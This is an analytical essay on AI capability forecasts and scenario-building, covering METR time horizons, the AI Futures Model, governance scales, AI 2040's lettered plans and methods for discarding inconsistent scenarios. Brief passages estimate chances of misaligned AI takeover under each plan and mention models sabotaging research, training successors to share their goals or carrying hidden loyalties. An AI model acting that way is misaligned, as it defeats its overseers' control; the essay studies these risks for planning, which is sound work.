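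In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November 2026 that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The 27 hours are how long the work takes a human, more than three eight-hour days, not how long a model works unattended. On tasks of that length, the model still fails half the time. The figure is not directly comparable with the 12 hours that GO-Science cited for February, because METR has since changed its tasks.

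At this pace, three more doublings would take about 11 months and bring the time horizon to 216 hours, well over a month of full-time work. AI would then match the task length in GO-Science's middle trajectory by late 2027, two or three years before that scenario's date. But that trajectory also requires errors to be rare and covers most cognitive work, not just software.

It is uncertain how far the trend extends to work that cannot be scored automatically. Companies train models by rewarding correct answers, which is easiest in the fields where METR can most easily test them. METR therefore added tasks that need judgement. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical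 arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on hard-to-score tasks, so the weakness may not last. For now, time horizon is better evidence about an AC than about a SAR, which has to choose what to research.

The measurement has technical problems too. In December 2025 Kokotajlo noted that the people used to time the longer tasks tended to be more skilled, and that a quirk of curve-fitting can lower a model's time horizon when the model gets better at some tasks. Longer tasks also cost more to build and time. He feared that METR would have almost given up on measuring them by 2027, when planners would most need to know whether the trend was bending upwards.

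### How the AI Futures Model produces a date

The model starts from inputs and works towards an ability, with a feedback loop on the way:

1. It projects the leading company's computing power and human research staff, both of which it expects to grow more slowly in later years.
2. It estimates how much these inputs improve the software. Better software gets more out of each chip, and the model combines it with the computing power used in training into one quantity, "effective compute".
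3. It converts effective compute into a time horizon, using METR's trend. The AC arrives when the time horizon reaches a length that the forecaster has chosen.
4. As AI improves, it takes over more of the coding, and this speeds up the software improvement in step 2.
5. After the AC, the model tracks how fast AI's research taste improves until it reaches a SAR, and then continues towards ASI.

The forecaster runs the model many times with different assumptions. If 30% of the runs reach a milestone by 2029, the estimated probability of reaching it by then is 30%.

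In December 2025 Kokotajlo's median date for the AC was late 2029. With the parameters of his colleague Eli Lifland, the model gave late 2030, but Lifland moved his own median to mid-2032 to allow for errors in the model and possible shortages of training data. He gave a 10% chance of the AC by mid-2027 and a 10% chance of a date after 2085. He also gave a 30% chance that ASI would follow the AC within a year and a 60% chance within three years.

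The shape of the time-horizon trend has a large effect on these dates. Under steady exponential growth, the time horizon is always finite, but an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite one. The forecasters therefore prefer a curve on which each doubling is easier than the last. With Kokotajlo's other assumptions unchanged, steady growth would have delayed the AC by five years, to 2034. If he also used the faster recent doubling time of about four months, the date moved back to 2030. All of these choices were compatible with the data he had.

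The speed of the later stages depends on two opposing effects. As AI's taste improves, each experiment yields more information, but good ideas also become harder to find. The model expresses the balance as a ratio, *b*, which is the time one doubling of the multiplier takes divided by the time the previous doubling took. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If *b* is 0.7, roughly the value in *AI 2027*'s model, the next three take 4.2, 2.9 and 2.1 months, and the total never exceeds 20 months, however many doublings follow. If *b* is 1.2, the next three take 7.2, 8.6 and 10.4 months, and progress from this source gradually slows. The December model's median was 1.2, but 38% of its runs had a value below 1. Growing computing power makes the full takeoff faster than these figures suggest, because *b* covers only improvements in taste.

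The December model forecast the superhuman coder for December 2031, almost five years later than its predecessor's date of January 2027. Most of the delay came from rebuilding the model rather than from news about AI. Assuming a smaller effect from partly automated research added about two years, and some of that came from fixing a bug. Slower growth in computing power and staff added about a year, as did counting the computing power that experiments need. New estimates of the model's parameters added another year, including 0.6 years because measured progress fell short of expectations.

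### Four forecasts in eleven months

During 2026 the forecasts moved back towards earlier dates:

| Forecast | Estimate | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | AC: Kokotajlo late 2029, Lifland mid-2032 | Rebuilt model |
| April 2026 | AC: Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland earlier by a similar amount | Faster growth in time horizons; impressive new coding models |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier; Kokotajlo gives even odds of a SAR before 2029 | New ways to estimate when coding is fully automated |
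| 10 November 2026 | SAR likely in 2027; 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues adopted a shorter doubling time, but part of the change came from Kokotajlo cutting the time horizon he thought an AC would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, doubted whether any finite time horizon corresponded to an AC. They preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Their method doubles the part of the uplift above 1, so an uplift of 1.5 would grow to 2, then 3, then 5. Coding uplift is closer to what the milestone means, though reliable measurements of it are scarce.

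In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used METR's assessment to calculate that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of this happening by November. The update also put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In February, however, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had found that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the predicted pace.

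To get a new date, Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs of the model that matched a speed-up of 1.7 in November. In those runs, the median date for a SAR was February 2027. The median moved later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, because this ruled out many of the runs with the steepest growth. Simpler extrapolations, which don't use the full model, mostly gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. The final forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

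The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them start from the same acceleration at Anthropic. METR said that a true speed-up as low as 1.3 would not surprise it. If that were the figure and AI caused 80% of it, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2. Filtering the model's runs also has a weakness, because it keeps only a small tail of runs from a model that had just failed to predict the result, and the forecasters could not say with confidence why it had failed. Even so, a SAR in 2027 is now a case that planners should include, though a set of scenarios that contained nothing else would rely heavily on one contested measurement.

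### From ability to impact

Putting TED-AI in the 2027 column of a scenario does not justify showing most office workers losing their jobs in the same column. By definition, TED-AI *could* automate 95% of remote jobs, but it need only be efficient enough to do a tenth of them at once with half of America's AI computing power. If the computing power needed grows in proportion to the number of jobs, a system that barely qualified could do about a fifth of them with all of America's AI computing power. Employers would also need permission to use the system and a reason to reorganise.

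Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that this writer has merged:

- **Capability existence** is the first time a system with the ability exists, probably inside the company that built it.
- **Operational deployment** is the point at which widely used products or workflows include it.
- **Societal transformation onset** is the point at which it begins to have measurable, large-scale effects on productivity, jobs, security or relations between states.

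The gaps between milestones can be long. After American factories began to adopt electricity, sector-wide productivity gains took another two to four decades. AI may spread faster because companies can deliver it over the internet. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. A sufficiently capable AI might also help arrange its own deployment. Nobody knows how much these factors will shorten the gaps, so a writer should treat their length as a separate assumption.

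GO-Science's scenarios contain both kinds of gap. In Take-Off, the US government gets the leading systems first, close allies get limited access several months later, and the public waits several months more. Slow Burn and Open Frontier both score 1 for capability. Slow Burn also scores 1 for adoption and for labour displacement, but Open Frontier scores 3 for each because cheap open models lead firms to give AI more autonomy and lay off more staff.

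A writer can separate the stages by giving one milestone several dates. For example, TED-AI might exist inside a company in early 2028, reach ordinary customers that autumn and begin to affect national unemployment in 2030. A government that waited for the unemployment figures before protecting the model from theft would be two years late, because an attacker could steal it as soon as it existed. Retraining programmes could start later, when officials would have a better idea of which jobs were disappearing.

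## Describing governance inside and outside AI companies

Scenario writers usually give governance at least two dimensions. Internal governance is a company's control of its own models, and external governance is the set of constraints that governments and international bodies place on the company. Writers separate the two because a company's security affects how likely an attacker is to steal a new model, while the government's chance of knowing that the model exists depends on what the law makes the company disclose.

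### Why one scale is not enough

Companies and governments make decisions at different speeds. A chief executive can postpone a training run in an afternoon. A government acting alone can also be quick. According to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, the US government could order American companies to slow down with little preparation, though some measures might need Congress. An international agreement takes longer because at least one more government has to consent, and then all of them have to accept the same auditors.

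A company also sees its own test results before regulators do, and regulators mostly see what it reports. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the duty depends on one definition whose scope is unclear. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a repository of software packages, and LawAI thinks this uncertainty may be part of the reason.

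A single score from weak to strong would hide these differences. One country might have strict AI laws and companies whose models any foreign intelligence service could copy, while another has no AI law and excellent security. Both would score in the middle, but only the first needs to worry much about theft. Kilian and colleagues likewise separated corporate and international governance in their 14 dimensions.

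### Inside the company

Rules on release and pausing set out what a company must establish before it trains or releases a model, and what would make it stop. Who can change these rules matters a great deal. A company that writes its own threshold can also interpret it, as the dispute over the words "or expects" in Anthropic's policy showed.

Security determines how long a lead lasts. The AI Futures Project judged that American companies were far from being able to keep out a hostile state. If that is right, a company that is a year ahead of its Chinese rivals could lose its lead in a single theft. A country that slowed its research while it improved security might even end up further ahead.

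Release rules do not cover what a company does with a model before release, which is when a model that speeds up AI research may matter most. The AI Futures Project has proposed that companies wait at least nine months after a model finishes training before using it for AI research. The public would then often get a model before the company's own researchers could use it. The rule would also delay when a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals.

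The last feature is whether anyone can overrule the chief executive. Formal powers are a poor guide. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within a week, after most of the staff threatened to leave. *AI 2027* splits into its two endings at a committee's vote, so the story depends on that committee having real authority.

A writer could give each feature four values:

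| Feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release and pause rules | Company decides case by case | Published policy that the company can rewrite | Outside auditors check compliance | Outsiders can halt training or release |
| Security of model weights | Criminals could steal them | Keeps out criminals but not hostile states | Keeps out most state attacks | Keeps out a state with help from insiders |
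| Use before release | No restrictions | Company tests the model first | Fixed waiting period | Outside approval needed |
| Check on the chief executive | None in practice | Board can object | Board or risk officer can withdraw a model | Outside body can overrule the whole company |

### Outside the company

National law ranges from voluntary commitments to licences, with many proposals in between. In June 2026 Google's president of global affairs called for an industry-backed body under federal oversight that would set standards and verify voluntary audits (Walker 2026, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes American states as trying various approaches in the meantime.

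A strict-sounding law can still permit a lot of risk. The AI Futures Project's preferred long-term rule would have independent assessors estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe and would cap that risk, in a worked example, at 1% a month. With three companies at the cap, the combined risk passes 40% after about 17 months. In the same example, assessors put the risk of AI takeover at 75% for a full-speed takeoff and at around 40% if the United States enforces the rule while staying ahead of China. The forecasters stress that they are highly uncertain about the real risks.

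State control of developers needs its own scale, because a government can take over AI companies to speed up AI development. The Defense Production Act already gives the US president emergency powers over industry. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* complained that it never considers a simple government takeover, although voters who dislike AI companies might well favour one.

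An international agreement can also exist without verification. The Biological Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspection system. A treaty on AI could be just as strict and still leave each side to trust that the other is complying.

| Feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National law | Voluntary commitments | Duty to disclose and report incidents | Compulsory standards and audits | Licence needed to train the most powerful models |
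| State control | Companies choose their own course | Government can block a release | Government directs research or computing power | One state-run project |
| International agreement | None | Talks or shared guidelines | Binding US–China limits | Binding limits on most countries |
| Verification | Each side's word | Declarations of chips | Inspectors in data centres | Continuous technical monitoring |

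Higher numbers mean more constraint, which isn't always safer. For example, a state-run project scores 4 for state control even if its purpose is to win a race. Eight features with four values each give 65,536 configurations, so a writer should vary only the features relevant to the question and hold the rest fixed.

### Where late 2026 falls on these scales

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. This is still a 1 on the scale for national law, but release and pause rules at the six companies could move from 2 to 3 if the auditors get real access. Minimum standards for internal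 controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they have standards to audit against.

Anthropic went further by itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. This wait rates a 3 for use before release, at one company, though it is about a twentieth of the nine months the AI Futures Project suggested. Forecasters at the Project estimated in December that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Smaller-scale research at Anthropic continues in the meantime. The announcement also leaves the check on the chief executive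 unchanged, because a company can drop a rule it adopted voluntarily.

AI companies now differ enough that a scenario writer has to choose which company's value to use. For theft, this should be the least secure company with a dangerous model, and for the pace of research, the leading company.

Abroad, the EU's reporting duty rates a 2 for national law. The dialogue on AI between the United States and China also rates a 2. The think tank IFP wants the US government to use that dialogue to prepare verification measures, which suggests that verification is still at 1. According to IFP, over 1,300 employees of frontier companies asked the US government in July to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* also argues that no single lab should decide the pace of AI, and would leave that decision to democratic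 processes.

### The plans in *AI 2040*

*AI 2040* presents combinations of government and company behaviour as lettered plans. The letters come from *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, a 2025 post by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who later became one of the scenario's six authors. The post sorts futures by how much political will there is to deal with misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from those its developers intended. In Plan A, political will is greatest and countries reach a strong international agreement. With less will, the US government helps its companies gain time (Plan B), or the leading company uses its own lead to work on safety (Plan C). In Plan D, only a small group of employees takes the problem seriously.

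*AI 2040* turns these levels of will into options for the United States in 2029 and adds Plan S, a shutdown. Eli Lifland defined and compared them in a supplement, *Comparing Possible Plans*, which Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, summarises:

| Plan | Government | Companies | Time from Automated Coder to AI able to take over | Chance of avoiding misaligned takeover | Authors' odds that it happens |
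|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Makes a verified international deal to slow down | Publish nearly all research | About 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B | Sabotages China's AI work to widen the US lead | Spend the extra lead on safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Uses domestic regulation to gain at least two months, without sabotage | Comply | About 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| C | No domestic regulation to slow AI | Leader slows by at least a month for safety | About 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
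| D | Light-touch regulation | Race at nearly full speed, with at least 1% of resources for safety | About 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |
| S | Halts frontier progress for at least a few years | Keep running existing models | Not estimated | Not estimated | Counted under "other" |

The times and the chances of avoiding takeover are Lifland's medians, assuming the government or companies attempt the plan from early 2029. The last column gives the range across five of the authors. The supplement uses "Plan E" for the case where companies spend less than 1% of their resources on safety.

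C and D differ mainly in the leading company's internal governance, and C+ adds external governance to C. Lifland thinks moving from D to C raises the chance of avoiding takeover by 15 percentage points and that domestic regulation adds only five more, though he is "very much not confident" in the precise numbers. C lasts barely a month longer than D, so most of the 15-point gain must come from how the company uses its time and computing power, which outsiders will find hard to check.

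The co-authors disagree most about the plans they like least. Their estimates of the chance of avoiding takeover range from 10% (Daniel Kokotajlo) to 55% (Greenblatt) under Plan D, but all fall between 70% and 81% under Plan A. Greenblatt elsewhere puts the risk of misaligned takeover under Plan C at about 20%, which is hardly higher than the risk under A. The two figures may rest on different assumptions, but someone with his views would seem to need another reason to prefer A, such as preventing a few people from gaining control of everything.

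Plan B shows why state control needs its own scale. In this scenario, the president merges the work of the main American labs into one project and refuses to let foreign inspectors into US data centres, so it scores 4 for state control and 1 for verification. The authors fear that a government could easily carry out the plan's sabotage but skip its slowdown.

They are more sympathetic to Plan S, and say it might be better than A. Under S, governments would ban research into better algorithms and track most AI chips, while existing models kept running. They still recommend A because they expect a shutdown to collapse within about a decade, after which the race would resume with less safety research completed. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, doubts that A would work as written but thinks that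 attempting it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to S.

### What Plan A would have governments do

In the scenario, the United States proposes the deal in 2029 and China accepts. Neither trusts the other, so they start with things that are easy to check:

1. **Count the chips.** Companies that have bought the equivalent of more than 10,000 H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, declare them. Within a year the count covers every company with more than 0.001% of the world's AI computing power.
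2. **Pause training.** Each side sends inspectors to the other's data centres and fits devices that confirm nobody is training a new model. Companies can go on selling access to existing models.
3. **Open up research.** In 2030 training restarts, and companies have to publish almost all their AI research. What customers do with the models stays private.
4. **Raise the ceiling together.** Regulators in both countries allow more capable models at the same rate. In 2035, when AI matches top experts in every field, they pause again to work on alignment. The climb to superintelligence resumes in 2040.

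By the end of the first year, each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI computing power. In the scenario, 0.001% is about 2,800 H100s, so 1% would be about 2.8 million. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander gives a figure of 1.5% and reports the team's calculation that a secret project with that much computing power would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The deal therefore has to achieve its purpose within roughly that time.

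Publishing research lets rivals and outside experts spot a dangerous training method or a hidden loyalty built into a model. It also gives companies less reason to race, since competitors get every discovery and dozens of firms can catch up. But a secret project can read the same papers, and officials can't recall an algorithm once it is published. The governments therefore hold back new algorithms and let progress come mainly from more computing power, which officials can cut off by switching off data centres.

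This solution creates a further danger. If the deal collapsed in 2034, both countries would own enormous data centres and could race much faster than before. The proposed safeguard is "mutually assured compute destruction". China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds in Mongolia, so each could lose its computing power to the other soon after breaking the deal. In the online discussion of the scenario, one contributor preferred restricting the supply of chips and letting algorithms improve more freely, and thought this alone might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Restricting chips would also leave less idle computing power for a renewed race.

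### Would the United States and China agree?

Plan A is unlikely by its creators' own estimate, and critics have concentrated on China's part in it. The scenario assumes that by 2029 China is clearly behind, fears American dominance and so prefers an enforced tie. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that Beijing will see things this way. It puts the American lead in models at perhaps eight months and points out that China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else. A confident, rising China may therefore not accept one of the most invasive deals in history to avoid a defeat it doesn't expect.

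One of the scenario's authors replied that if China catches up, their argument that China would want a deal becomes much weaker, but the United States will have more reason to want one. That is true, but both governments must want the deal in the same year. The country in the lead will sign only if it fears losing control of AI, or being attacked, more than it values its lead. Plan A therefore depends heavily on what leaders believe about alignment, and few scenario writers treat those beliefs as a dimension.

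The terms of a deal are another difficulty. Mowshowitz reports arguments that China would accept equality with the United States but not permanent second place, and that America will insist on staying ahead. If both are right, no deal is possible. Plan A offers equality only in its capability ceiling, which is the same for everyone. According to Hamamoto, the agreed shares of computing power and robots are 35% for the United States, 20% for China and 45% for the rest of the world. Mowshowitz answers that many peace treaties contained concessions that looked impossible until the day they were signed. Those treaties show that such a deal can happen, but not that it is likely by 2029.

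Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, objected that Plan A does not address what happens to Taiwan, where much of the world's advanced chip production is located. The answer to this objection in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* repeats that the status quo is terrible for China and that Beijing will realise this as American models improve, but it does not mention Taiwan. A writer who used the plan would have to fill that gap, because joint control of the chip supply means little if the American and Chinese governments are in conflict over Taiwan.

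Other readers worry about cheating. The scenario gives a secret Chinese project a less than 10% chance of success and concludes that China would not find it worthwhile. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog replied that China would gain by joining and cheating even if the project failed, because the deal slows the US down. The deal also slows China's declared research, but a country that is behind can benefit from a shared limit without cheating. The commenter's point is therefore a better explanation of why the US might refuse the deal than of why China would cheat on it.

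The deal's lack of a procedure for settling disputes may be its hardest problem to fix. In the scenario's 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after release. American regulators want to ban the work and Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents threaten and shout at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a mutual ban. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that governments would hardly let a rival destroy their most valuable industry without first agreeing how to handle such arguments. Nuclear deterrence also has a clear signal because radar can detect a missile launch, but experts might disagree for months over whether an AI project had become dangerous.

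The author replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, would gladly adopt a better design, and still considered the loose version an improvement on the present. This answers whether the world would be safer with the deal, but not the objection that the missing rules would discourage governments from signing.

By August the AI Futures Project had itself suggested starting with domestic rules, which don't require China's agreement. Its options include requiring companies to devote at least 70% of their computing power to serving customers and 25% to published safety research. China would slow down too, because it learns a good deal from American models and algorithms. The Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if America stopped completely. Domestic rules could therefore gain about a year at most, compared with years or even decades for an international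 agreement.

### Input, result or choice

These disputes are hard to settle partly because a writer can put the same treaty into a scenario in different ways. GO-Science leaves British policy out of its scenarios and treats other countries' cooperation as given, so officials can try several policies against the same background. This works only if British policy would not change that background much, which is a reasonable assumption for the outcome of US–China talks but less so for how fast British firms adopt AI.

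CFG includes a multilateral safety agreement as one of its dimensions, so a planner can compare futures with and without one. The comparison shows how much the agreement might help, but not how to reach it. *AI 2040* recommends such an agreement and predicts only what would follow if it were adopted. It can therefore describe side effects in far more detail, such as what happens to spare data centres, but it does not estimate how likely adoption is.

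Governance can also result from earlier events in a scenario. In the part of *AI 2040* set before 2029, Congress passes a transparency law that changes little, and AI then dominates the 2028 election. From 2029 the scenario treats the two main governments differently. Astral Codex Ten explains that America is wise by authorial choice, while its rivals have to behave believably. The American offer is thus an authorial choice and the Chinese acceptance is a prediction, although the story presents both in the same tone.

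Richard Ngo, who helped critique drafts of the plan, called this "selective optimism" because readers can't easily tell which parts are goals and which are there for realism. The authors said in their response to Krier that they wished they had done better at this, and they published a separate supplement of assumptions. A writer could also label each governance value in the scenario itself as assumed, predicted or recommended. If "China accepts" were labeled "predicted", readers would know it needs evidence.

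## Combining the dimensions and discarding inconsistent futures

If the dimensions have n₁, n₂, …, nₖ possible values, there are n₁ × n₂ × … × nₖ configurations. Writers have to discard nearly all of them. Some are internally inconsistent, some are too implausible to plan for, and many are too similar to another configuration for the difference to matter to planners. Writers' reasons for discarding a configuration vary a good deal in quality.

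### A small case with 27 configurations

Take three of the dimensions described so far, with three values each:

- **Capability:** AI automates coding, AI matches top experts, or superintelligence exists.
- **Internal governance:** minimal, outside audits, or a pause that the company holds to.
- **External governance:** voluntary commitments, national licensing, or a verified treaty.

This gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 configurations. A writer could read through them all, but it is quicker to check the values in pairs, because a contradiction between two values rules out every configuration that contains both. In this table a cross marks a pair that cannot go together:

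| | Minimal | Outside audits | Pause held | Voluntary | Licensing | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI automates coding | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| AI matches top experts | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Superintelligence | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Voluntary commitments | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – |
| National licensing | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – |
| Verified treaty | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – |

A licensing law or a verified treaty would force the company to do more than the minimum, so neither can be combined with minimal internal governance. Excluding those two pairs removes six configurations, one for each level of capability under each regime. A company that is holding to a pause is not building superintelligence, and excluding that pair removes three more. No configuration contains more than one excluded pair, so 18 of the 27 remain.

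Each cross or tick depends on how the writer has defined the values. The pause excludes superintelligence only if both values describe the same company. If "capability" means the best AI anywhere, a rival could have built superintelligence during the pause, and the three excluded configurations become possible again. Superintelligence under a treaty gets a tick because the treaty in *AI 2040* eventually permits it. A treaty with a permanent ceiling on capability would require another cross, leaving 17 configurations.

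### Ritchey's cross-consistency assessment

Tom Ritchey, who developed a computer-aided form of morphological analysis at Sweden's defence research agency in the 1990s, made this kind of check a standard part of the method. A small group of experts first builds Zwicky's box of dimensions and values. In the cross-consistency assessment, the group then judges whether each pair of values from different dimensions could coexist. Software lists the configurations that contain none of the pairs the group ruled out, and the group can then fix one value, such as a verified treaty, to see which values remain possible in the other dimensions.

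The small case has 27 pairs and 27 configurations, so checking pairs instead of whole configurations saves no work. Ten dimensions of three values each give 59,049 configurations but only 405 pairs, which a group could judge in a few days.

Ritchey distinguishes three grounds for rejecting a pair. Some pairs are logical contradictions, such as a company that observes a pause while training a larger model. Others are possible in principle but very implausible given what people know about the world. Minimal internal governance under a licensing law is one example, since it could occur only if the government passed the law and never enforced it. A group may also reject a pair on normative grounds, because it considers the combination unacceptable. Planners will not prepare for futures they have deleted, and Ritchey wants groups to make normative rejections with great care and label them clearly.

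For a fully worked example it helps to leave AI for a moment. Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024), in *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, wrote scenarios for human civilisation 1,000 years from now, as a guide to the signs of technology that astronomers might look for on other planets. They rated each pair of values from 0 (no consistency) to 3 (high consistency) and did this for two separate boxes:

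| | Economy, politics and society | Technology |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | 3 | 5 |
| Configurations | 16 | 360 |
| Pairs to judge | 20 | 113 |
| Score needed to keep a pair | 2 or 3 | 3 |
| Pairs rejected | 8 (40%) | 50 (44%) |
| Configurations left | 3 | 11 |

The two boxes had a similar share of rejected pairs, but one lost 81% of its configurations and the other lost 97%. A configuration survives only if every pair in it is consistent, and a configuration with three dimensions has three pairs, while one with five has ten. Wrongly rejecting a single pair therefore matters more in a large box than a small one may suggest. A value can also disappear without anyone deciding to drop it. The political system "rule by none" disappeared because every configuration that included it contained at least one rejected pair.

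Haqq-Misra and colleagues also used a stricter cut-off for technology, after remarking that fewer scenarios would make the later analysis easier. The number of scenarios they kept therefore partly reflects how many they wanted. They had the language model Claude draft arguments for and against each pair, which saved a lot of time, though they had to correct some of its assessments.

Checking values in pairs can miss an inconsistent future, because three values can be compatible two at a time and still be impossible together. For example, a company might be able to afford any two of a huge training run, a long safety programme and low prices, but not all three. A writer has to look for such cases separately, and the number of triples grows much faster than the number of pairs as values are added.

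### From 32 combinations to five at GO-Science

GO-Science produced the British government's first set of scenarios, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), by checking outcomes in pairs and then voting. The team grouped 27 smaller uncertainties into five critical ones and gave each two extreme outcomes for 2030, such as "more safe" and "less safe", which made 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The team admitted that using only two outcomes was unrealistic, but it needed a manageable number of combinations and could add the detail back later.

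The team then tested every outcome against every other and removed 19 combinations that seemed particularly implausible or incoherent, leaving 13. Experts voted to help pick five that were diverse and interesting enough. The methodology chapter does not list the rejected combinations or the pairs of outcomes that ruled them out, so an outsider can't check whether a future is missing because it was impossible or because the team found it hard to imagine.

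All 13 scenarios had already passed the consistency test, so the vote chose among them on other grounds, and a different group of voters could well have chosen another five. GO-Science also deliberately left out largely benign futures. It wanted scenarios that would challenge policymakers, and most of the experts it consulted thought a good outcome would need government action, which the scenarios exclude. The gloomy tone of the set is therefore not a finding about AI.

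For the 2026 edition, GO-Science kept the general method, rewrote the scenarios and added Augmented Growth to give a better balance of risks and opportunities. It scored each of the five on its six axes:

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
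| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Six axes with five possible scores each allow 15,625 configurations, so five scenarios are a very small sample. They are well spread, though, because any two differ on at least five of the six axes.

That spread makes the scenarios hard to compare, because almost everything changes at once from one to the next. Take-Off is the only scenario with capability at 5 and the only one with security at 1, so an official who finds that a policy fails there cannot tell whether very capable AI or insecure AI caused the failure. The two scenarios with the largest job losses both have cooperation at 1, so the set does not show how a country might handle mass unemployment when governments are working well together. To find out, the official would have to write a variant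 that changes only one score.

### Checking the Centre for Future Generations' 512

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) had nine true-or-false dimensions and so 2⁹ = 512 configurations. It looked at pairs and triplets of values and discarded whatever it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to decisions. It published four exclusions. Applied strictly, one after another, they have this effect:

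| Excluded combination | Reason given | Configurations left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 512 |
| No scalable alignment, no automated AI research | Misalignment is less of a risk if AI is less capable | 384 |
| Escalating US–China rivalry, no automated AI research | Governments would probably not race without the gains from automated research | 320 |
| Clear front-runner, narrow US lead, no multilateral agreement | The two kinds of lead conflict | 280 |
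| Powerful open-weight models, inadequate guardrails | The scenarios should focus on misuse | 210 |

The published rules cut the number of configurations by a factor of about 2.4. CFG then reduced the remaining 210 to about ten, a factor of 21, by grouping similar futures and deciding which ones it had to include. Most of the reduction therefore came from judgement. CFG also set the target of ten by judging how many scenarios readers could cope with.

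Only the exclusion about leads rests mainly on a contradiction, and that contradiction holds only if a narrow US lead means less than a year, the first of CFG's two conflicting descriptions. Even then, it holds only when the front-runner is American. If a Chinese developer were two years ahead of everyone else, the leading American developer would be less than a year ahead of China, so both supposedly contradictory statements would be true. The rule excludes this future, which many planners in Washington would want to keep.

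The exception for a multilateral agreement makes more sense, because CFG allows the front-runner to be an international consortium, which could be far ahead while the American and Chinese developers stay close to each other.

The exclusion about guardrails contradicts CFG's explanation of it. CFG says it left out futures with powerful open models but *without* large-scale misuse, because misuse is what policymakers need to prepare for. Its guardrails dimension is true when safeguards are enough to prevent such misuse. The rule should therefore exclude open models with adequate guardrails, but as published it excludes open models with inadequate ones. This is very probably a mistake, because the finished scenario that ends in automated hacking has the combination that the published rule excludes. Correcting it replaces 70 of the 210 configurations with 70 others. Even the corrected rule fits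 the explanation poorly, because the guardrails dimension covers closed models and biological design tools, and a closed model's guardrails do little to stop misuse of an open one.

The other two exclusions are based on relevance and plausibility. Read strictly, excluding futures with neither scalable alignment nor automated research would rule out the world as it was when CFG wrote. CFG probably meant that alignment makes little difference in such futures, in which case it should have merged the two alignment values instead of deleting one. The claim about rivalry is debatable, because two governments might each spend $10 billion because neither has automated AI research yet and both want to develop it first.

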